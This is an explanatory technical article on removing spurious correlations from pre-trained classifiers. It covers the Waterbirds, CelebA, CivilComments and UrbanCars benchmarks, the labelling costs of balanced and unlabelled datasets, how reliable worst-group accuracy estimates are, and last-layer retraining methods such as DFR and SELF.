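# Debiasing a pre-trained model with a small group-balanced dataset and a large dataset without group labels

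## Spurious correlations, groups and the two datasets

A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and a class that holds in a model's training data but not in general. An attribute is any property of an example other than its class, such as the background in a photo of a bird when the class is the kind of bird. Classifiers learn these links easily, and then fail on examples where the link does not hold. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital instead of on signs of the disease.

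Such a model is much harder to repair when the training examples are not all labeled with the attribute, which is usually the case. A developer may have a trained classifier, a few dozen or a few hundred examples with attribute labels, and many thousands without them. Debiasing the classifier means using these to change it so that its predictions stop depending on the attribute.

### How a classifier comes to rely on the background

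The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classes are waterbird (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbird. The attribute is the background, which is water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

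A group is the set of all examples that share one combination of class and attribute value, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. The 4,795 training images divide into 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land are the minority groups: they break the spurious correlation and are rare in the training data. (Some papers attach these figures to the wrong birds. Kirichenko and colleagues list the four sizes in an order that makes waterbirds on water the largest group, and an appendix by Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, gives waterbirds 76.8% of the images, which is the landbirds' share.)

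Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the model's prediction for the input $x_i$ is from the true class $y_i$. A rule based only on the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. The other 240 images have a twentieth of the weight in the average, so the model can easily remove most of the loss by using the background.

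Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including those in the rarest group. On new images, its accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0%. Most likely, the network memorised the few exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background one by one, which did little to help it classify new images of waterbirds in forests.

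The same model scored 97.3% on average. That average weights each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land have a share of 1.2%. A model could misclassify every one of them, get everything else right, and still average 98.8%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, write it as

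$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\} \,\big|\, g\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class, the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups. In practice one sorts the test examples by group, computes the share that the model gets right in each, and takes the lowest figure. This requires group labels (annotations saying which group each example belongs to) on the test data, even for a method that trains without them.

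### Three more benchmarks

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs where the class is hair colour, blond or not, and the attribute is gender. Women make up 94% of the blond class, while men and women are almost equally common in the non-blond class, so the only minority group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 images. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM model that reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

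CivilComments contains comments on online articles, which people have rated as toxic or not. The attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, and its link to the label is much weaker than in Waterbirds. An identity is mentioned in 58% of toxic comments and 38% of the others. The dataset has two versions. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, records eight identities separately (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), giving 16 overlapping groups, since one comment can mention several identities. Other researchers merge the eight into a single yes-or-no attribute and get four groups, of which toxic comments without any identity are the rarest. The lowest group accuracy is taken over 16 groups in one version and four in the other, so results on the two versions are not directly comparable.

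UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues assembled, has two spurious attributes. The classes are urban cars (sedans, hatchbacks) and country cars (trucks, vans), and each image also contains an urban or country background and an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each attribute independently matches the class in 95% of cases, so the rarest of the eight groups are the two in which neither attribute matches, with 10 training images each. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that an ERM model reaches 98.5% accuracy on this dataset when the test groups have the same proportions as in training, but 20.0% in the worst group. Because the two classes are already equal in size, balancing classes cannot replace balancing groups.

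The table lists the size of every group. The counts for the first three datasets come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), and those for UrbanCars follow from the proportions that Li and colleagues chose.

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
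| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 |
| | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 |
| | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 182 |
| CivilComments, four groups | Not toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 25,159 |
| | Not toxic, identity | 90,337 | 14,966 |
| | Toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 2,111 |
| | Toxic, identity | 17,784 | 2,944 |
| UrbanCars, in each class | Both attributes match | 3,610 | about 62 |
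| | Only the background mismatches | 190 | about 62 |
| | Only the object mismatches | 190 | about 62 |
| | Both attributes mismatch | 10 | about 62 |

The validation column matters because many experiments draw their group-labelled examples from the validation set. In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues chose the background for each bird and split each class in the validation set evenly between the two backgrounds, so it has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the much larger training set. They warn that a validation set in a real application would normally be as skewed as the training data. In UrbanCars, the test set is as small as the validation set, so a single image changes a group's accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

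### Embeddings, the last layer and the case for correction

All the layers of a neural network classifier except the last turn the input into a vector of numbers, called the embedding. The last layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. If $z$ is the embedding, the scores are $Wz + b$, where $W$ has one row of weights per class and $b$ has one constant per class. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 entries, so with two classes the last layer has 4,098 adjustable values, compared with about 23.5 million in the rest of the network.

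The division matters because the error may lie in only one of the two stages. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ERM model on ordinary Waterbirds images and on similar images with a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on those with the grey background. The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. This finding underlies deep feature reweighting (DFR), which fits a new last layer on group-balanced data and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

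The term "pre-trained" can be misleading here because most of these models have been trained twice. In the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments, a network usually starts with weights learned on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and is then trained with ERM on the biased dataset. The pre-trained model to be debiased is the result of both steps.

The obvious alternative is to retrain the whole model from scratch with more weight on the minority groups. Xue and colleagues object that the original training data may no longer be available in full and that repeating the training is prohibitively expensive. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes last-layer retraining as logistic regression on the learned embeddings, with much of the benefit of adjusting the whole network at a fraction of the computation. Kirichenko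 and colleagues needed only minutes on one graphics processor to retrain the last layer, even for large ImageNet models.

Xue and colleagues also argue that nobody can infer the minority groups from a model that has already absorbed the bias, which is too strong as a general rule. A network that fits every training image makes no mistakes on those images, so its errors can't be used to find the minority examples among them, but it still makes mistakes on new data. Hill and colleagues describe one method, automatic feature reweighting, that uses these mistakes by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the ERM model does badly.

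A bigger pre-trained model still needs debiasing. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, trained a linear classifier on the unchanged embeddings of CLIP, a large model that many developers use for image features. On UrbanCars, the classifier reached 81.18% accuracy overall and 38.71% in the worst group.

### The balanced set and the large set

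The first dataset, the balanced set, is a small collection with group labels and the same number of examples from each group. Each entry is a triple $(x, y, a)$ of input, class and attribute. To build it, someone has to look at examples one at a time and, because minority groups are rare, discard many from the common groups. This is expensive, and LaBonte and colleagues note that privacy or fairness concerns can also be obstacles, as one would expect when the attribute is gender or religion.

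The second dataset, the large set, is unbalanced and has no group labels. It may be part of the original training data or newer data of the same kind, and it usually has the same spurious correlation. Papers often call it "unlabelled", which has two meanings in this setting.

In most work on this problem, "unlabelled" means only that the group labels are missing. Each example still has a class label, so it is a pair $(x, y)$. For example, the developer knows that a picture shows a waterbird but has no record of the background. The method of Xue and colleagues needs these class labels because it combines each example chosen from the large dataset with one from the balanced dataset, normally of the same class.

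In the harder case, the class labels are missing as well, so each entry is only an input $x$, such as a comment that nobody has rated for toxicity or an unlabeled photograph. A developer must then predict the classes before matching examples by class or even computing an ordinary training loss. The model available for predicting them is the biased one, so its errors will fall mostly on the minority groups. A method that works when only group labels are missing may therefore be unusable here, or may need an extra step that introduces its own errors.

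Neither dataset is enough by itself. The size of the rarest group limits the size of the balanced set. Taking 56 images from each group of the Waterbirds training data gives 224 images, under 5% of the total, and the UrbanCars training data yield 80 images out of 8,000. With so few examples, even a last layer of about 4,100 parameters can overfit, and the classifier may perform similarly poorly on every group. The large set is more varied, with thousands of birds in different poses and lighting, but the background predicts the class in 95% of the images. Ordinary training on this set makes the model rely on the background again.

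## How many group labels to collect, and what for

Developers need group labels to train, tune and test a debiased model. They use some to build the balanced training set. They use others to compare settings, such as different penalties on large weights, and keep the setting with the best worst-group accuracy. They use the rest to measure how well the finished model does. The test labels have to be separate from those used for training and tuning, because a model looks better on the examples that shaped it than on new ones.

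Published counts of group labels often leave out the labels used for tuning. Xue and colleagues drew a balanced set of 20 comments per group from one half of the CivilComments validation set, but chose their settings on the other half, which has about 22,600 comments with identity labels. Even methods that train without group labels usually need some for tuning, and *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) describes these labels as critical to the methods' worst-group accuracy.

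The number of tuning labels matters more for some methods than for others. *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues) lists results for automatic feature reweighting, which uses group labels only for tuning. With 5% of the validation labels (about 60 images on Waterbirds) instead of all of them, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.4% to 86.6% on Waterbirds and from 82.0% to 77.5% on CelebA. The spread between runs on Waterbirds rose from 1.1 to 4.7 points.

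LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that their own method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), was less sensitive to the number of tuning labels. SELF adjusts the last layer on 20 to 500 held-out examples that probably include many from minority groups. It still worked well with 1% of the tuning labels (6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA). Six images are too few to rank settings reliably, so most of the settings were probably about equally good. Cross-validation can also save labels, because it uses the same ones in turn for training and tuning.

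### The cost of a balanced set

Ten examples from each of the four Waterbirds groups make a balanced set of 40, but someone has to inspect many more images to find them. Suppose an annotator goes through $N$ images in random order, and $K$ of them belong to the rarest group. The expected number of images inspected before the $l$-th example of that group turns up is

$$\frac{l\,(N+1)}{K+1}$$

The $K$ rare images divide the other $N-K$ images into $K+1$ stretches, each with expected length $(N-K)/(K+1)$. To reach the $l$-th rare image, one passes through $l$ stretches and $l$ rare images, and the sum of their expected lengths simplifies to the formula.

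An annotator has to inspect about 840 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images to find ten of the 56 waterbirds on land, and by then will almost certainly have found ten examples of each other group too. If the class labels are known, the annotator can search each class separately. Finding ten waterbirds on land then takes about 195 inspections among the 1,113 waterbirds, and finding ten landbirds on water takes about 199 among the 3,682 landbirds, for a total of about 395. Labelling the whole training set would take 4,795 inspections.

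The table gives the same calculation for three datasets. These are expected values based on the group sizes, so an actual search could be somewhat shorter or longer.

| Dataset | Random order | Random order within each class | Full annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 841 | 395 | 4,795 |
| CelebA | 1,173 | 198 | 162,770 |
| UrbanCars | 7,620 | 7,275 | 8,000 |

Class labels help most in CelebA because blond men are under 1% of all images but nearly 6% of the blond class. Searching within classes saves less inspection work as the balanced set grows. An annotator searching this way would still have to inspect about 2,210 Waterbirds images to find all 56 waterbirds on land and 56 images from each of the other groups.

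The time it takes to label groups depends on the attribute. A glance is enough to tell whether a bird has water behind it, but Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, put the time to label a medical image at 2 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 395 images would take 13 to 99 hours, and 4,795 images would take 160 to 1,200 hours.

The annotator should also keep the labels of images left out of the balanced set. A search through 395 images produces 395 group labels, including about 185 for waterbirds on water and 189 for landbirds on land. If the model has not trained on these images, they are enough to test it on both majority groups.

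UrbanCars needs so many group labels because it has two spurious attributes. With $k$ binary attributes, each class splits into $2^k$ groups, so a balanced set with $l$ examples per group needs $2^k l$ examples per class. Treating the eight CivilComments identities as separate attributes would give 256 groups per class, or 5,120 comments across both classes at ten per group, and some combinations may not occur. WILDS avoids this by using overlapping groups, each defined by a single identity.

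As the number of attributes $k$ grows, the number of examples an annotator must inspect grows even faster than the balanced set. If each attribute independently differs from its usual value for the class in 5% of examples, only $0.05^k$ of the class differs on every attribute. Finding ten such examples takes about 200 inspections per class with one attribute, 4,000 with two and 80,000 with three. UrbanCars has only ten such examples in each class, so an annotator who needs all ten has to go through almost the whole dataset.

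### Inspecting likely minority examples first

An annotator can find minority examples sooner by starting with images that the biased model gets wrong. This requires class labels and images that the model has not memorised. LaBonte and colleagues ranked held-out examples by the model's loss. On CelebA, blond men made up 25% of the highest-loss examples, compared with 1% before ranking. On CivilComments, toxic comments that mention an identity made up 51%, compared with 7%. At a share of 25%, an annotator would find ten blond men in about 40 images.

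However, these examples may be poor training data. When LaBonte and colleagues adjusted the last layer on the misclassified CivilComments examples, worst-group accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 80.5% for randomly chosen comments. The adjusted model still got almost all of the selected comments wrong, so many of them were probably mislabelled or too difficult for the existing embeddings. The minority examples in the developer's balanced set could end up being unusually hard. Such examples are also useless for testing the original model, because they were selected for being ones it got wrong.

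Another approach is to look for examples on which two models disagree, for instance the final model and a copy saved early in training. This needs no class labels. LaBonte and colleagues explain why it can work with a simplified last layer that adds up a core feature $\phi_{\text{core}}$ and a spurious feature $\phi_{\text{sp}}$. If the two models give the spurious feature weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and the total weight on both features is the same in each, their disagreement is proportional to

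$$|\beta_1-\beta_2|\;|\phi_{\text{core}}-\phi_{\text{sp}}|$$

In a minority example, the features have opposite signs, which makes the second factor large. If both models rely equally on the spurious feature, the first factor is zero and the annotator learns nothing from disagreement. In the experiments, disagreement with an early copy raised the worst group's share from 7% to 24% on CivilComments but only from 1% to 2% on CelebA.

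Using a single model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label is riskier. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses a problem with one core and one spurious feature to show that a biased model can be highly confident in a large region where its predictions are wrong, so an annotator who labels only uncertain examples would never see that region.

One can also rank images by the attribute itself. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, started from a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, because the individual entries of its embeddings are easier to interpret. For each class, a person looked at the images that most strongly activated each of five important entries and decided whether the entry detected the object or something incidental. Each image's score was the average activation of the incidental entries, after standardising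 each entry within the class. In Waterbirds, the lowest-scoring waterbirds were on land.

Wang and colleagues retrained the last layers of five ImageNet models on the 100 lowest-scoring images in each of 357 classes. The accuracy gap between high-scoring and low-scoring images shrank by 10 to 20 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Neither retraining on 100 random images per class nor retraining on misclassified images closed the gap. But they used the same scoring method to choose the training images and to define the gap, so the result would be more convincing with human group labels for the test images.

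If the attribute is a visible object, an ordinary object detector can rank the images. *SpurLens* (2025) compared a detector's rankings with human judgments for randomly chosen classes from COCO (a collection of everyday photographs) and ImageNet. For COCO, people agreed that the object was present in 89% of the images ranked in the top ten and absent from 96% of those in the bottom ten. For ImageNet, the figures were 84% and 95%. An annotator looking for minority examples would therefore waste few inspections at either end of the list. The method is of little use for attributes such as gender or writing style.

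The first few labels can also speed up the rest of the search. *SpurCon* (2026) averages the embeddings of a few annotated images for each attribute value and compares new images with these averages, without training another model. An annotator could use the comparison to decide which images to inspect next.

### Curating concept images from outside the dataset

Yang and colleagues labelled none of the dataset and instead collected separate pictures of the attribute. For Waterbirds, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 50 pictures of land (bamboo and broadleaf trees) and 50 of water (oceans and lakes). The pictures did not need to contain birds. They passed these through the biased model and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. The classifier's weights give a direction in the embedding space that runs from water to land.

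The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between this direction and each image's embedding. A mixture of two bell curves fitted to the similarities divides the images into land and water. Combining this estimate with the known class gives each image an estimated group, which is used for both training and tuning. Yang and colleagues then trained a new model with GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group.

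Worst-group accuracy reached 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ERM. GroupDRO with the true labels was only about one point better on each. The estimated labels had an average precision of only 76% on Waterbirds and 78% on CelebA. Four concept images, two for each background or gender, were enough to beat a method that finds groups by clustering, and 40 gave results close to those of methods that tune on real group labels.

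The content of the pictures mattered much more than their number. The prompts for Waterbirds had named the kinds of land and water that appear in the dataset. With generic pictures of land and water, worst-group accuracy fell to 53.1%, lower than with no correction. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with pictures of men and women in general and 87.9% with pictures of celebrities' faces. Yang and colleagues could detect the failure on Waterbirds because the test images have true group labels. A developer who relied on concept images alone could not detect it, so the method can replace group labels for training and tuning but not for testing.

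### How many labels a test needs

Suppose a model's true accuracy in a group is $p$ and the developer tests it on $n$ random examples from that group. The standard error of the measured accuracy, its typical distance from the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points. A model that gets nine of ten examples right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 56% to over 99%. Ten examples per group may be enough to retrain a last layer, but they provide very little evidence about whether the retraining worked.

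Testing can easily be the largest item in the labeling budget. Estimating a group's accuracy $p$ with a margin of error $m$ at 95% confidence takes about $1.96^2\,p(1-p)/m^2$ test examples from that group. For a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 138 examples per group at 90% accuracy, or 552 for four groups, and 323 per group at 70% accuracy. If new data had the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, finding 138 examples of each minority group would require inspecting about 5,500 images, even if their classes were already known. That is roughly 14 times as many as for a balanced set with ten examples per group.

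Some benchmarks also lack this precision. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 90% in that group has a margin of error of 4.4 points. Many published differences between methods on CelebA are smaller than that. Testing both methods on the same images removes some of the noise from the comparison, but the spread papers report between training runs does not include the uncertainty from having so few test images.

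Worst-group accuracy has a further problem, which is that the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If $\hat A_g$ is the measured accuracy in group $g$ and $A_g$ the true one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat A_g\big] \le \min_g A_g$$

The lowest measured group accuracy tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy, because taking the minimum favors groups that scored low by chance. If a model's true accuracy were exactly 90% in all four groups, the lowest measured accuracy would average 80% with ten test examples per group and about 87% with 138 per group. With 16 groups of 138, it would average about 85%. The underestimate is small when one group is clearly worse than the others, because chance then rarely changes which group scores lowest. It is largest when the groups have similar accuracies, as they do after successful debiasing.

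Tuning creates an error in the opposite direction. A developer who tries 30 settings and keeps the one with the highest worst-group score will tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance on the tuning examples.

### Combining a few test labels with many unlabelled examples

Semi-supervised auditing uses unlabelled examples to make the estimates for each group more precise. The method of Gao and Gronsbell is for cases where the group of every example is known but most of the true classes are missing. Within each group, they use the labelled examples to fit a regression that predicts the true class from the model's score, its yes-or-no decision and any other available information, such as a patient's age. The regression then gives each unlabelled example $i$ a probability $\hat m_i$ of being positive. If $D_i$ is 1 when the model's decision is positive and 0 otherwise, the estimated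 true positive rate (the share of positive cases that the model detects) is

$$\frac{\sum_i D_i\,\hat m_i}{\sum_i \hat m_i}$$

The unlabelled examples show precisely how often each score and decision occurs in the group, so the few labels are needed only to estimate how these relate to the true class. Even if the regression doesn't have exactly the right form, the estimate approaches the true value as the number of labels grows, as long as the regression includes a constant, the score and the decision. An older method with stricter assumptions doesn't have this guarantee. In one simulation, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap between groups only about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% with 1,000, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

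Gao and Gronsbell tested their method on a model that detects depression from hospital records, with 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. Their estimates of the gaps between white and non-white patients in true and false positive rates had at least 43.5% lower variance than estimates from the labelled patients alone. On chest X-rays, with 500 labelled and 64,740 unlabelled images, the variance of the estimated gap between men and women fell by 60.9% for the true positive rate and about 49% for the false positive rate. (The paper gives the second figure as 56.3%, which does not match the efficiency ratio of 1.97 beside it.) A 43.5% reduction in variance makes the margin of error about a quarter smaller. If the variance of estimated worst-group accuracy fell by the same proportion, 78 labels per group with the method would give the same margin of error as 138 without it.

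In the usual debiasing problem, the large set instead has class labels but no attribute labels. The formula still applies if we redefine its quantities. Within one class, let $D_i$ be 1 when the model classifies example $i$ correctly, and let $\hat m_i$ be the predicted probability that the example has a certain attribute value, such as a land background. The ratio then estimates the model's accuracy in that group. Gao and Gronsbell did not test this version, so its gain in precision is unknown.

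The labelled examples must be a random sample from each class, and the model must not have trained on any example in the audit. Images that an annotator inspected in random order qualify, but a set found by looking for likely minority examples does not, unless the developer corrects for how it was chosen. Very small groups remain a problem. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the confidence intervals missed the true value too often, with or without the unlabelled data.

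## Retraining the last layer on the small balanced set alone

The simplest way to use a balanced set is DFR, the last-layer retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues, which does not use the large set. A few hundred balanced examples are enough for very good results on the standard image benchmarks, but much of the gain disappears with only ten examples per group.

### The steps of DFR

The developer passes every example through the ERM model once and saves the embeddings. The next step is to keep all the examples of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group. After rescaling each embedding entry to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over these balanced examples $B$, the developer discards the old last layer and fits a new one by logistic regression:

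$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \sum_{i\in B} \ell(Wz_i+b,\; y_i) \;+\; \lambda \lVert W\rVert_1$$

Here $z_i$ is the rescaled embedding of example $i$, and $\lVert W\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This $\ell_1$ penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier ignores most embedding entries. Its strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values, fitting the layer on one half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other. They then refitted the layer on the whole validation set with the best value.

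They drew a balanced set and fitted the last layer to it ten times, then averaged the weights. On CelebA, averaging three fits instead of using one raised worst-group accuracy from 85% to 88.6%. Averaging helps because each draw includes different examples from the larger groups. A developer with exactly ten labelled examples per group has only one possible draw, so averaging adds nothing.

DFR throws away surplus examples from the larger groups, although one could instead keep them and sample each group equally often. Results on this choice conflict. Hill and colleagues found that discarding the surplus was consistently better on CelebA. In the experiments of LaBonte and colleagues, discarding was about one point better on CelebA but two to three points worse on CivilComments and on MultiNLI. (MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows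 from it or does neither, and negation words such as "no" tend to accompany contradictions.)

The balanced set should contain examples the network has not already been trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew them from the training set instead of the validation set, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds, from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments. They attribute the drop to the network having already fitted its few minority examples, so that the embeddings of those examples no longer resemble the embeddings of new ones. To check this, they removed the minority groups (blond men, in CelebA) from the ERM training data and used them only to retrain the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments, and hardly changed on Waterbirds.

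### What the ERM model has already learned

DFR works only if the embeddings already contain the information needed to identify the class. The ERM model's accuracy on birds with a grey background suggested that they do. Kirichenko and colleagues made the test harder by training a network on Waterbirds without any minority examples, so that the background predicted the class perfectly. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images but 94% on birds with grey backgrounds, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds. They also found that a model's score for an image is roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. A new last layer can therefore reduce the influence of the background while keeping the information about the bird.

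These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have been able to recognise birds before the biased training. Without ImageNet, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.0% on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images. With ImageNet weights and no training on the biased dataset, it reached 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. So the useful features for Waterbirds come largely from ImageNet, while many of those for CelebA come from the biased training.

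Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half, which determined the class, showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, a network with a new last layer was almost as accurate as one trained without the top half.

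When the top matched in every training image, the ERM networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer still did well on digits and clothes but not on vehicles. These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because embeddings from a network trained on the top digits alone gave 92.5% on the bottom digits and 92.1% on clothes. The network trained on both halves did clearly better only on the bottom digits, where it reached 99%. The evidence for DFR is therefore much stronger when the training data contain at least a few exceptions to the spurious correlation.

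### From hundreds of examples to ten per group

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first two columns of results come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the last two from Xue and colleagues, who ran DFR as a baseline for DISPEL, their method of mixing the two datasets. The smallest group in half of the validation data limited the size of their largest balanced set. That group has about 66 images on Waterbirds and 91 on CelebA. CivilComments here has 16 overlapping groups.

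| Dataset | ERM | DFR, whole validation set | DFR, largest set from half | DFR, 10 per group (20 on CivilComments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.8 | 81.8 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 87.3 | 72.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 68.5 |

With the larger sets, DFR lowers average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. It can also greatly improve a very poor starting model, and raised one Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%.

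Reducing the balanced set to ten images per group lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA. Average accuracy also fell, from 93.5% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 90.2% to 76.1% on CelebA. The new layer is more likely fitting accidental details of the few images than relying on the spurious attribute again, which would have kept average accuracy high.

The 1.6-point drop on CivilComments may be due to chance, since it is smaller than the 3.0-point spread between runs with 20 comments per group. Xue and colleagues also stopped training when worst-group accuracy on their large tuning set was highest, which limits overfitting.

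One result doesn't fit the advice to use new data. DFR did better with ten images per group from the training set than with ten from the validation set, reaching 87.2% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. Xue and colleagues also tuned the relative weight of the two classes in those runs, and the results varied by 5.1 and 3.8 points, so it is unclear why the training images did better.

### Why a linear layer overfits

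Fitting a linear classifier to 40 images gives 40 equations in 2,048 unknown weights. Let $Z$ be the $40 \times 2{,}048$ matrix whose rows are the embeddings. If the rows are linearly independent, $Zw = t$ has a solution for any targets $t$. A linear classifier could then fit the images perfectly even with randomly assigned classes, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the classifier uses the bird.

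A rough calculation shows how easily a useless embedding entry can look useful. With $n$ examples in each class, the difference between the two class means of an entry unrelated to the class has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2/n}$$

measured in standard deviations of the entry itself. For ten images per group, $n$ is 20 and the result is 0.32. Among 2,048 independent entries of this kind, the largest difference would be about 1.15, so at least one useless entry would probably seem to separate the classes by more than a full standard deviation. With the 133 images per group of the whole Waterbirds validation set, the largest difference would be only about 0.3. Real entries are correlated, which makes both figures somewhat smaller.

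The $\ell_1$ penalty helps by setting most of the last layer's weights to zero. Even with about 500 Waterbirds images, Kirichenko and colleagues got 87.7% without the penalty and 92.9% with it. On CelebA, they got 86.0% without it and 88.3% with it. Retraining more of the network makes overfitting worse. Training a new final block of layers gave 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, and training the whole network from scratch on the balanced set gave 35.6% and 77.8%.

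### Balancing the classes instead of the groups

If group labels are scarce, one could retrain the last layer on a larger held-out set and balance only its classes. LaBonte and colleagues did this with half of each validation set, sampling every class equally often. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of this method with that of ERM, DFR and their SELF method. CivilComments has four groups here instead of 16.

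| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with balanced classes | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Last layer, balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| SELF, disagreement with an early copy | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| DFR, their version | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

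The group sizes explain most of the results for balanced classes. The Waterbirds validation set already has equal backgrounds within each class, so balancing its classes also balances its groups, and the method is practically the same as DFR. On CivilComments, balancing the classes gives the four groups shares between 19% and 31%, not far from equal. On CelebA, it raises the share of blond men only from about 1% to 3%, which still leaves 16 blond women for each blond man. The MultiNLI classes are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing.

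LaBonte and colleagues also measured how many minority examples the last layer needs. They started from a balanced set and replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class, keeping the total constant. With 23 blond men instead of 92, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 78.2% instead of 88.7%, still far above the 44.1% of ERM. On Waterbirds, the same reduction to a quarter brought accuracy down from 90.4% to 73.6%, barely better than ERM. (The paper states that the first quarter of the worst-group data brings 67% of the gain on average over four datasets, but its own table gives 56%.)

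### Selecting a small set without group labels

The best version of SELF overall selects the held-out examples on which the final model and an early copy disagree most. If $p$ and $q$ are the class probabilities from the two models, the measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. The developer obtains class labels for the selected examples and continues training the existing last layer on them with balanced classes. Starting from the existing weights instead of a fresh layer is meant to reduce overfitting on so small a set.

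This version came within about three points of DFR on all four datasets. Better group balance cannot fully explain this, because the selected CelebA examples still included hardly any blond men. Even randomly chosen examples gave 80.2% on CelebA (with a large spread of 6.4 points), compared with 73.7% for retraining on the entire held-out set with balanced classes. One possible reason is that LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to tune the learning rate and number of examples for SELF, including the random version, but kept the settings for ordinary last-layer retraining fixed.

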